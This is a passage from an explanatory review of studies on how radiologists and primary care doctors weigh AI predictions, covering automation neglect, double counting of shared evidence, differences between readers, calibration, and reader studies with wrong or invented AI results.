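The third is the AI's likelihood ratio. To estimate it, the researchers trained a statistical model on the experiment's data to predict the panel's answer, then calculated how much CheXpert's prediction should change the odds. Finally, they found the values of *b* and *d* that best reproduced the radiologists' final probabilities in 11,420 readings from the second and third designs.

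A radiologist can give different probabilities for the same X-ray on different days. This noise would distort the estimated weights, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to separate what the image showed from random variation in one radiologist's reading.

The researchers repeated the estimate under three assumptions about how radiologists judge the AI's evidence. The last column of the table gives the J-statistic, which is high when a model's errors follow a pattern that the right model would explain.

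| Assumption about the radiologist | *b* (AI) | *d* (own reading) | Misfit (J-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap with their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for the overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Also takes account of the patient's other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

In every row, the weight on the AI is well below the weight on the radiologist's own reading, so the finding of automation neglect doesn't depend on which assumption is right. The last column supports signal dependence neglect, because the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits far better than the other two. It is also the only model that reproduces the harm from middling predictions.

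With the weights in the first row, the doctor who saw a faint shadow and then a flag ends with an estimate of 46 percent. That is far too low if the flag was independent evidence, because the correct estimate would then be 80 percent, and 15 points too high if the flag only repeated the shadow. Telling this doctor to trust the AI more would reduce the error if the flag was independent and increase it if it was not.

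Agarwal and colleagues checked the explanation by grouping the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI's evidence. In the table, a positive number means the radiologists moved closer to the panel.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence seems | Share of readings | Observed effect of AI assistance | Effect if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it is | 25.1% | +9.5 points | +20.8 points |
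| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | −3.2 points | +1.0 point |
| To point the opposite way | 22.5% | −4.2 points | +8.5 points |

The radiologists' gains and losses occurred where the theory predicts them. Weighted by their shares, the three observed effects add up to about −0.2 points, which again is almost no change on average. Correctly combining the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's would have gained almost eight points, or about a third of the typical distance from the panel. Some of that gain probably comes from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities, since the statistical model estimated how far each person's numbers tended to be off.

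The model predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. For the first row, it predicts a gain of 1.8 points, about a fifth of the actual gain.

Radiologists lowered their probabilities when CheXpert's was close to zero. This contradicts another possible explanation, that they raise their probability when the AI's is higher but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower because they fear missing a disease, perhaps out of worry about being sued.

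CheXpert's percentages may also have been misleading, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. In the first design its predictions averaged about 31 percent, although the panel judged the two main findings present in only about 16 and 13 percent of cases. A radiologist who took the percentages at face value would overestimate the probability of disease in many healthy patients, whether or not they neglected the overlap. The three models don't test this explanation separately, because they use what each prediction meant in the data, which may differ from how radiologists read it.

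The size of the underweighting is also less certain than it appears from the figure of 0.26. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the unaided probabilities to match how often the panel found disease before estimating the weights, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. That is still automation neglect by the paper's definition, but barely. The model with signal dependence neglect again fitted best. With these weights, the doctor in the example would go from 31 to 69 percent, so the potential harm from counting the shadow twice would be larger.

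The evidence that these radiologists misjudged the overlap seems stronger than the evidence for any particular weight. The evidence of misjudgment depends on the assumption, which nobody can check directly, that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything they and CheXpert both saw in the image. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. The average and conditional effects don't depend on the model and held up under several other reference standards.

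### Giving the case to the AI or the radiologist alone

If radiologists use the AI's predictions this badly, a hospital might do better to show them fewer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to CheXpert alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees CheXpert's prediction. They based the choice on that prediction, valued the radiologist's time at $10, treated the AI as free, and tried a range of dollar costs for a missed disease.

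For airspace opacity, CheXpert should decide almost every case if a missed opacity costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51 percent of cases, most of them without seeing CheXpert's prediction. Radiologists did better than CheXpert when its predictions were uncertain, but seeing those predictions made them do worse. When CheXpert gave a very low probability, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but CheXpert alone still did better than radiologists who had seen the prediction.

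The best mix would make fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and save about $4.90 of the $10 per case. The researchers conclude that cases should be divided between radiologists and the AI, and that radiologists should rarely read with its prediction. They recommend this because of the mistakes radiologists make in combining the evidence, not because of the AI's quality. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should always have the prediction when they read a case, and at a cost of $10,000 per missed case, about four in five cases should go to a radiologist who has it.

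One of the authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, later made the argument to radiologists in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. He and his co-author, the physician Eric Topol, called for a clear separation of roles, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2025). Rajpurkar described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

A hospital would have several reasons not to adopt the calculated policy as it stands:

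- It treats one finding at a time. An X-ray that the AI can safely clear for airspace opacity may still need a radiologist for a fracture.
- Radiologists who know that only uncertain cases reach them might read differently. The experiment didn't test that.
- CheXpert is a research model from 2019 that shrinks every X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels. A more accurate successor would change which cases the AI should decide.
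- CheXpert displayed only percentages. A tool that marks the suspicious area gives the radiologist something to check, and could produce a different result.

The cases were also old, from patients with no earlier X-rays for comparison, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

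### An AI tool and an equally accurate test

The radiologists had to judge for themselves how reliable CheXpert's percentages were. They might also have given too little weight to any second opinion, whether or not it came from an AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) addressed both problems by telling doctors exactly how accurate an AI tool was and comparing it with a familiar test of the same accuracy.

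Their survey experiment ran in late 2025 with 372 Danish primary care doctors, from 21.5 percent of the country's clinics. Each doctor read six invented cases of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. A laboratory culture can confirm the infection but takes two to four days, so doctors usually decide on antibiotics earlier, with help from a urine dipstick test for white blood cells.

For each case, the doctor estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result that the researchers had chosen at random, and estimated the probability again. For 193 doctors, the result came from the dipstick. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the culture result from the patient's records and the dipstick. The researchers told both groups that their source had a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 60 percent.

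A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80 percent against 40), and a negative result is a third as likely (20 percent against 60). A doctor who initially puts the chance of infection at 50 percent should therefore raise it to 67 percent after a positive result and lower it to 25 percent after a negative one, whatever the source of the result.

The doctors moved by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41 percent) less after an AI result. Their own estimates of the dipstick's sensitivity and specificity beforehand averaged about 76 and 50 percent, slightly below the figures in the experiment, so they had not overrated it.

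Much of the gap came from doctors who hardly responded to the AI. In the AI group, 34.1 percent of doctors changed their probability estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7 percent in the dipstick group. The average therefore describes few individual doctors well.

Huang and colleagues estimated weights with the same kind of formula as Agarwal and colleagues, but separately for positive and negative results. The dipstick's weights were 1.07 and 1.12, close to the correct value of 1. The AI's were 0.87 for a positive result and 0.55 for a negative one. The table shows what these weights mean for a doctor who starts with an estimate of 50 percent.

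| Result | Correct probability | After the dipstick | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

With the AI, the doctor moves 15 points in either direction, as if a negative result were no more informative than a positive one. The doctors who did use the AI made the same mistake, responding to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick but giving its negative results much less weight.

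The likely reason is that doctors have learned a rule for the dipstick. Medical schools teach that a negative result on a sensitive test helps to rule out a disease, and Danish doctors know the dipstick as a test for ruling out infection. Doctors in the AI group had the same two accuracy figures but no familiar rule for using them. Showing a tool's sensitivity and specificity on the screen may therefore help doctors less than regulators and manufacturers hope.

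The weaker response to negative results affected treatment. When doctors had planned to prescribe antibiotics, they dropped the plan in 40 percent of cases after a negative dipstick, and the share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result. The cases were invented and had no true diagnosis, so it is impossible to know how many of those prescriptions were errors.

Because no group in the experiment received a new test unrelated to AI, the results can't separate distrust of AI from caution toward anything unfamiliar. The doctors also encountered the tool only briefly and never found out whether it had been right. Their behaviour may change with longer use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30 percent of an AI tool's positive results for blood clots in the lungs, but only 12 percent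 by the second year.

Some of the doctors' caution could have been correct, because the AI tool drew on patient records and the case description already included some of the same information, such as diabetes and current prescriptions. But when Huang and colleagues tested directly for whether these doctors allowed for this overlap, they found that the doctors did not.

### Counting the dipstick twice

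In three further cases, every doctor saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Huang and colleagues told 195 doctors that the AI tool had not used the dipstick result, which made the two results separate pieces of evidence. They told the other 177 that the tool had already used it, and repeated this on every decision screen. For this second group, the dipstick result added little or no new evidence.

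Both groups moved by about 21 points. They differed by only 0.2 points, when correct reasoning would have produced a difference of 7.3. This is more direct evidence that doctors neglected the overlap than in the chest X-ray experiment, because here the researchers assigned the overlap at random and told the doctors about it. Agarwal and colleagues had to infer the neglect from the fit of a model.

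The doctors' confidence that they could get more out of a dipstick than the AI tool had does not seem to explain the result. Fewer than 30 percent said they thought this, and excluding them did not change the result.

The repeated evidence also led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics. Some doctors first judged a mild case with the AI result alone. They later judged a case with the same symptoms and an equally accurate AI result, but this time they also saw the dipstick result that the AI had already used. When the results were positive, they prescribed antibiotics about 8 percent of the time in the first case and about twice as often in the second. This comparison rests on only 130 decisions by 80 doctors, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

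More than three-quarters of the doctors said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. Designers often show doctors the information behind a prediction to earn their trust, but doctors who see it may count it twice. Hiding it would prevent the double counting but make the tool more opaque and give doctors less to check it against.

### The reasons doctors gave

After the first six cases, Huang and colleagues asked the doctors to write in their own words what they had considered when deciding whether to use the AI's result. Doctors who used the AI were more likely to write that it drew on more data than they had, or to mention its accuracy. Doctors who ignored it were more likely to express general distrust or to object that they couldn't see how it worked. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Another called it "not a real tool but a computer program based on data". Since the doctors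 wrote these comments after making their decisions, some of the reasons they gave may be justifications rather than causes.

Danish administrative records provided evidence that didn't rely on the doctors' self-reports. Doctors who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that held more phone consultations and used microscopes less. They did not differ noticeably from the other doctors in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI, or the available measures of how well their clinics prescribed antibiotics. So there is little sign that they were worse doctors, or better ones who needed the AI less.

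None of the doctors mentioned legal liability. Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning blame to an individual doctor, and malpractice suits are very rare there. Doctors in the United States, where a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit, might well have given different reasons.

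## Differences between radiologists given the same AI

CheXpert's predictions barely changed the average accuracy of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. This could mean that the AI had little effect on anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and harmed others by about as much. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, as saying that "some are helped while others are hurt by it".

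Even if the AI had no effect on anyone, chance would put about half of the radiologists slightly ahead with it and half slightly behind, so the 48 percent figure alone can't show that radiologists respond differently to it. To show that, researchers have to find a spread between radiologists that is too wide for chance to explain.

Several groups have looked for patterns in the same data, which the researchers released publicly as Collab-CXR. The dataset contains the radiologists' probabilities for up to 104 findings per patient, 15 of which came with an AI prediction. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used it to study how to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. A reanalysis can correct the methods of an earlier one, but both use the same X-rays, the same 2019 AI model and many of the same people, so agreement between them is weaker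 support than a second experiment would give.

### Separating real differences from luck

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the 227 radiologists on all 15 findings. Of these, 107 took part in the first of the experiment's three designs. The other 33 took part in the second and worked for the Vinmec hospital group in Vietnam.

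For each reading, Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the average probability from the five panel members. If the panel's average was 95 percent and the radiologist gave 80, the error was 15 points. Agarwal and colleagues first rounded the panel's answer to 0 or 100, so the two sets of error figures aren't directly comparable. As before, a positive effect means the AI helped.

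Each radiologist read only 60 patients, and a few lucky or unlucky readings could make someone look much better or worse with the AI. Yu and colleagues therefore adjusted the estimates with a method called empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each radiologist's result toward the group average. The noisier the result, the harder the pull:

shrunken effect = (*V* × measured effect + *S* × group average) / (*V* + *S*)

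*S* is the variance that chance adds to this radiologist's result. *V* is the variance of the true effects across radiologists. The researchers estimate *V* by subtracting the average of *S* from the variance of the measured effects.

Suppose the group average is zero and the measured effects have a variance of 4, of which chance accounts for 3, so *V* is 1. A radiologist who seems to gain 4 points, with an *S* of 3, gets a shrunken effect of (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 4, or 1 point. A radiologist with the same measured gain but steadier results, and an *S* of 1, gets 2 points. If chance explained all the measured variance, *V* would be zero and every radiologist would get the same estimate.

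Over all 15 findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists, after shrinkage, ranged from −1.295 to +1.440 points, and the middle half of radiologists spanned 0.797 points. Their errors without the AI ranged from 6.083 to 14.175 points, and the middle half spanned 1.951 points. Measured by the middle half, radiologists therefore differed about 40 percent as much in how the AI affected them as in their accuracy without it.

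These effects look small partly because most of the 15 findings are uncommon. Nearly every radiologist correctly gives a low probability for a shoulder fracture that isn't there, so the AI can do little to make their estimates better or worse. The effects varied far more on the broadest question, whether the X-ray is abnormal, ranging from −8.914 to +5.563 points. Radiologists' estimates on this question were often far from the panel's. Even with the AI, average errors ranged from about 23 points in the most accurate group to 44 in the least accurate.

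Yu and colleagues also converted the probabilities into yes/no answers. Averaged over the findings, each radiologist's sensitivity rose by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points with AI, while the change in specificity ranged from −4.0 to +3.1 points. So where the AI made a radiologist's yes/no answers worse, the main reason was probably extra false alarms rather than missed disease.

### Experience, specialty and earlier use of AI

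A hospital that wanted to give the AI only to the radiologists it helps would need a way to identify them. Yu and colleagues used survey responses from 136 of the study's radiologists to test three characteristics that a hospital could easily look up: years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools.

They first calculated the best possible result for a predictor. A perfect split of the radiologists at the median, into those who gained more and those who gained less, would give average effects of +0.472 and −0.357 points, a gap of about 0.83. This gap is only a benchmark and adds no evidence that radiologists really differ, because splitting any list of numbers at its median produces two groups with different averages.

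The researchers then fitted a simple model to the three characteristics of half the radiologists, used it to predict who would gain more in the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The average effect was +0.070 points for the radiologists with higher predicted gains and +0.091 for those with lower predicted gains. This is the reverse of the predicted order, but the difference was far too small to mean anything.

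None of the characteristics did better when tested alone. Previous AI use seemed to matter for edema (*p* = 0.009), but testing 15 findings will produce a few such results by chance, and this one was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Results for AUROC were similar.

Several earlier reader studies, including one with mammograms, had found that experience affects how readers respond to AI. Yu and colleagues point out that such studies often measured how much readers changed their answers, not whether the answers became more accurate. A junior reader who changes many answers may improve some and worsen others, and end up with the same net change in accuracy as a senior reader who changes few.

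However, the characteristics in the chest X-ray data were crude. The model divided experience into six years or less and more than six, and only 35 of the 136 radiologists specialised in chest imaging. The confidence intervals around the two group averages were about 0.3 points either side, so the analysis could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. It would probably have detected a difference close to the 0.83 of a perfect predictor.

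### Why weaker radiologists seem to gain more

The least accurate radiologists appeared to benefit most from the AI when Yu and colleagues used all the cases to measure both a radiologist's unaided error and the effect of the AI. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.309 points of extra gain (*p* < 0.001). One would expect this pattern, since the least accurate radiologists have the most room to improve and CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

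Most of the AI's apparent benefit to weaker radiologists was an artefact of regression to the mean. A radiologist who has bad luck on the cases read without the AI looks weak, and will probably have more ordinary luck on the cases read with it. The improvement then looks like a benefit of the AI.

Suppose four radiologists are equally skilled, each with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI they use has no effect on their accuracy. They read two batches of cases without the AI, and by chance, each radiologist's average error on a batch is either 13 or 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone's average error with the AI is exactly 10.

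| Radiologist | Error, batch 1 | Error, batch 2 | Average of both | Apparent gain, both batches | Apparent gain, batch 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 13 | +3 | +3 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 10 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 7 | 13 | 10 | 0 | +3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | −3 | −3 |

If researchers use both batches to measure skill and gain, A appears to be the weakest radiologist and gains 3 points, while D appears to be the strongest and loses 3. An AI that has no effect therefore seems to help weaker radiologists and harm stronger ones.

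The link disappears if the researchers judge skill from batch 1 and gain from batch 2, because luck on the first batch then no longer affects the measured gain. A and B, who look weak on batch 1, gain 3 and lose 3, which averages to zero. C and D, who look strong, also average zero.

Yu and colleagues used a method they call split sampling. They measured a radiologist's skill on all of their unaided cases except one, used the remaining case to measure the gain from AI assistance, and repeated this for every case. The association between unaided error and gain was still positive, but no longer significant. Across five groups ordered from lowest to highest unaided error, the average effects were −0.25, −0.21, +0.59, +0.30 and −0.42 points, with no steady trend. Without split sampling, the same analysis had given −1.15 for the most accurate group and positive effects for the other four.

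Noise in the measure of skill makes any real link look weaker than it is, and split sampling doesn't fix this. If only 80 percent of the measured variance in skill is real, a true slope of 0.5 will appear as 0.4. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the real share and dividing the measured slope by it. In the analysis without split sampling, the correction raised the slope from 0.309 to 0.357, which implies that about 87 percent of the measured variance was real. A poor measure of skill is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a clear link.

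Weaker radiologists may still gain more from AI on particular findings. Before correction for multiple tests, weaker performance was associated with larger gains on three findings (lesions, atelectasis, and whether the X-ray was abnormal), but no association remained after correction.

Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were generally also more accurate with it. Average errors with the AI ranged from 8.0 points in the group that had been most accurate without it to 14.9 points in the group that had been least accurate.

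### The size and direction of the AI's error

The accuracy of the individual prediction mattered much more than any characteristic of the radiologist that Yu and colleagues had data on. They grouped the readings by how far CheXpert's probability was from the panel's average and compared radiologists' errors with and without the AI in each group.

| Distance of CheXpert from the panel | Effect, all readings | Effect when CheXpert was too low | Effect when CheXpert was too high |
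|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.679 | +2.483 | +0.398 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.509 | +2.698 | −2.933 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.556 | +2.089 | −5.018 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.569 | −3.560 | −6.968 |
| Over 80 | −16.845 | No readings | −16.845 |

About four-fifths of the readings are in the first row, where the AI brought a small gain. The losses in the other rows were larger but came from fewer readings, so they nearly cancelled the gain. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones and can be misled by the inaccurate ones.

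The estimate of −16.845 is the most striking in the table and the least certain. It comes from only 371 of roughly 215,000 observations, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −24.3 to −9.4. Each finding on an X-ray contributed about 44 observations on average, so the 371 probably come from only about eight patient-finding pairs. A few unusual X-rays could therefore strongly influence the result.

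For eight of the 15 findings, including airspace opacity, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, more accurate AI predictions were associated with better effects on radiologists' performance. For bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), more accurate predictions were associated with worse effects. The researchers found no clear overall trend when they measured performance by AUROC.

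The third column of the table shows that when CheXpert's probability was 20 to 60 points too low, radiologists did better with it than without it. A wrong prediction can help if the radiologist's own estimate is wrong in the opposite direction. For example, if the panel's average is 50 percent and CheXpert's probability is 20, a radiologist who lowers an initial estimate of 90 to 80 ends up closer to the panel.

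Yu and colleagues warn against reading a mental mechanism into these results, because the panel's probability, the radiologist's own estimate and the way the radiologist uses the AI can all vary with the AI's prediction. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that radiologists resist the AI when it wrongly dismisses disease and follow it when it raises a false alarm.

CheXpert's prediction can be 60 points too low only if the panel's average is at least 60 percent, and 60 points too high only if the panel's average is at most 40 percent. The third column therefore describes mostly patients who probably have the finding, and the fourth mostly patients who probably don't. Whether a radiologist saw the AI's prediction was random, so the comparison within each cell is fair, but comparing one cell with another means comparing different patients. To isolate the effect of the error, researchers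 would have to show different predictions for the same X-ray, including some they made up.

A hospital also cannot use the table to decide when to show the AI's prediction, because nobody knows how wrong the prediction is until the correct answer is available.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

A radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to judge which is more likely to be right, and judging this well depends partly on how well the radiologist knows their own accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether how well people know their own accuracy affects how much they gain from an AI.

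The researchers recruited 732 people online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces, half of which were of people over 21. For each photo, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. A random 493 of the participants also saw an AI's probability for half of the photos. The AI, a 2018 neural network that estimates age from a face, was more accurate than about 94 percent of the participants working alone. The researchers told participants that it did better than the average person but worse than the best.

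The answers participants gave without the AI provided two measures. Accuracy was the share of photos they put on the correct side of 50 percent. Calibration was the gap between a participant's average confidence and their accuracy, with a minus sign so that a higher score means better self-knowledge. Someone who was 80 percent confident on average but right 70 percent of the time scored −10. About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

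The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5. The gain was 2.16 points smaller for participants whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and 1.35 points larger for those whose calibration was one standard deviation better. Participants who had low accuracy and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident participants did relatively worse on photos where the AI was right, as one would expect if they rejected too many of its correct results. Underconfident participants did relatively worse on photos where the AI was wrong.

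Caplin and colleagues measured skill and gain on separate photos, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. Among their 239 participants who never saw the AI, better calibration made no detectable difference to accuracy, which suggests that calibration matters specifically for using the AI. The journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (*Management Science*, 2026), has the same conclusions.

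Guessing ages is very different from reading chest X-rays. Daniel Martin, one of the paper's authors, applied its measures to radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. The November 2026 version uses all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR. He treated a probability above 50 percent as a yes, compared it with the panel's yes or no, and averaged the results over the 15 findings with AI predictions. He followed Yu and colleagues in leaving out each patient in turn when measuring a radiologist's skill.

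By these measures, the radiologists were right 90.09 percent of the time without the AI and 90.61 percent with it. The table shows how the gain, in percentage points, changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each trait.

| Traits in the analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (*p* = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (*p* = 0.960) |
| Both together | −0.685 (*p* = 0.005) | +0.493 (*p* = 0.026) |

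Calibration alone did not predict which radiologists gain from AI assistance. It helped only when comparing radiologists of similar accuracy, a condition that is easy to leave out when citing the result.

Both coefficients are larger in the last row because the two traits are correlated. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.7, so more accurate radiologists also tend to know their accuracy better. Higher accuracy is associated with a smaller gain and better calibration with a larger one, so the two partly cancel. This could explain why weaker radiologists did not clearly gain more in Yu and colleagues' analysis, because they had more room to improve but were often worse at judging when they needed help.

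According to the joint model, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 points. A radiologist with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7. But few radiologists fit either description, because more accurate radiologists also tend to be better calibrated. The coefficient of 0.493 is also a small difference, equal to one more correct answer in about 200, or one more correct finding for every 13 or 14 X-rays.

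### How firm the link with calibration is

Martin repeated the analysis in many ways. The coefficient for calibration was always positive, but in about half of the checks it was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

| Analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All 227 radiologists | −0.685 (*p* = 0.005) | +0.493 (*p* = 0.026) |
| Equal weight for each radiologist | −0.704 (*p* = 0.015) | +0.501 (*p* = 0.054) |
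| Readings with clinical history | −0.509 (*p* = 0.032) | +0.263 (*p* = 0.239) |
| Readings without clinical history | −0.908 (*p* = 0.009) | +0.636 (*p* = 0.063) |
| Calibration measured in ten probability bands | −0.655 (*p* = 0.029) | +0.363 (*p* = 0.238) |
| First and second designs only | −0.654 (*p* = 0.026) | +0.393 (*p* = 0.132) |
| Third design only | −0.697 (*p* = 0.052) | +0.812 (*p* = 0.009) |
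| 140 radiologists, approximating Yu and colleagues' sample | −0.431 (*p* = 0.195) | +0.337 (*p* = 0.246) |

Some of these analyses use fewer radiologists or readings, so a loss of significance doesn't mean the link is absent. Other checks supported the link. For instance, the coefficient rose to 0.671 (*p* = 0.001) when Martin replaced the expert panel with the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment.

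The dependence on the third design is more troubling, because the gain measured in that design includes any benefit of a second look at the X-ray. Radiologists who know which of their answers are doubtful might make good use of a second look even without an AI. Without this design, the evidence for calibration is weak.

An average over 15 findings may also be a poor measure of how well radiologists know their own limits. Most of the findings are absent in most patients, so a radiologist can be confident and correct on many of them without facing a hard decision. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* found that calibration varies between diseases, so a radiologist could know their limits well on one finding and badly on another.

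Martin did not preregister the analysis and describes the results as associations, not as effects of changing someone's calibration. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. Neither they nor Martin tested whether such training would help people use an AI.

Radiologists' calibration may also change with AI support. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) measured how closely 11 radiologists' confidence followed their accuracy, and how much more often they were right when confident than when unsure. Two of the 11 did well on both measures without AI support, and eight did with it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a radiologist's calibration when working alone may poorly predict their calibration with an AI tool.

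### How much weight each radiologist gave the AI

Two radiologists can have the same gain while treating the AI very differently. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights *b* (on the AI's evidence) and *d* (on the radiologist's own reading) for each of the 68 radiologists in the second and third designs. They shrank the estimates toward the average, as Yu and colleagues had done.

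Individual radiologists' weights varied around values close to the overall estimates of 0.26 and 0.88. In an invented example, three radiologists each put the chance of a finding at 50 percent before seeing an AI result with a likelihood ratio of 9. The first, with a *b* of 0.1, moves to 55 percent. The second, with the average *b* of 0.26, moves to 64 percent, and the third, with a *b* of 0.5, moves to 75 percent. The result barely affects the first radiologist's estimate but could well change the third's recommendation.

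Giving the AI more weight doesn't necessarily make a radiologist more accurate. When radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, giving the AI more weight makes them gain more from good predictions and lose more from misleading ones. This may be one reason a radiologist's net gain is hard to predict from any single trait.

### Testing each radiologist with the tool

The data show that the AI affects radiologists differently, but not how to predict whom it will help. Yu and colleagues conclude that, without reliable predictors, it is necessary to measure each radiologist's response under realistic conditions before deciding whether to give them the AI.

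Such a test would take a lot of reading. In Martin's data, the gain in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.38 percentage points across patients. Using that as a rough guide, a test with 60 patients would measure a radiologist's average gain with a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than twice the average gain of 0.52. A hospital would need at least 350 patients, each read once with the AI and once without, to distinguish a true gain of one point from no gain. Radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient in the experiment, so each would need about 33 hours to complete the test. A test on one finding where the effects vary widely, such as whether an X-ray is abnormal, might need fewer patients.

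The result would also apply only to the tool and display tested, and perhaps only for a while. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists got better at using CheXpert as they saw more cases, because the experiment presented the conditions in random order. Hospital records can cover a longer period, but each radiologist reads different patients, so it is harder to tell whether differences come from the radiologists or their cases.

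## Reader studies with wrong AI results

CheXpert's largest errors in the chest X-ray experiment were too rare to show much about how radiologists respond to serious AI errors. To include more errors, researchers can run a real AI tool on past cases and pick many that it got wrong, or they can invent results and tell readers that an AI produced them.

Researchers can test readers with a real AI tool's errors or with invented ones. Radiologists could encounter the real errors at work, but these tend to occur on difficult images, which readers also get wrong on their own. Researchers can assign an invented error to any image, including an easy one that no current tool would misread. With either method, they also need readings done without the AI to tell how many of the readers' mistakes it caused.

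### Computer-aided detection

The first evidence came from older, rule-based programs for mammograms, known as computer-aided detection (CAD). In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave one group of readers mammograms with CAD marks and another group the same task without them. When the program had failed to mark a cancer, 21 percent of the readers with CAD reported one, compared with 46 percent of the readers without it, according to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). The two groups were made up of different people, so differences between the readers may explain part of the gap.

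CAD nevertheless spread widely in the United States. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in a 2026 opinion article (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*) that insurers were paying for it years before studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Current tools are far more accurate, but readers still face the same problem when a tool fails to mark a cancer.

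### Invented BI-RADS categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

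RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists five radiologists in the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

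The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 percent combines the benefit of right AI suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, although people often cite all of it as harm. It combines the two because it compares readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without the AI. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have chosen the correct category for half of the mammograms, the right suggestions would have added about 30 points and the wrong ones would have taken away about 30.

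The same figures contain a good deal of under-reliance. Someone who copied every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right on 28 of them, or 70 percent. Weighted in the same proportions, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62 percent, the middle group 64 and the very experienced 71. So most of the participants would have done better by copying a system that was wrong three times in ten, because they also rejected about one right suggestion in five. (Some of those rejections were probably small disagreements, since a neighbouring BI-RADS category counts as wrong.)

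It is also hard to say how much the radiologists should have trusted the tool. It had just been right ten times out of ten, and they had no warning that its accuracy was about to drop, so part of what looks like excessive trust was a sensible response to misleading information.

### A box on the image and a record in the file

Bernstein and colleagues also used deception but included a reading without AI. Between September 2020 and January 2022, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed biopsy-confirmed lung cancer.

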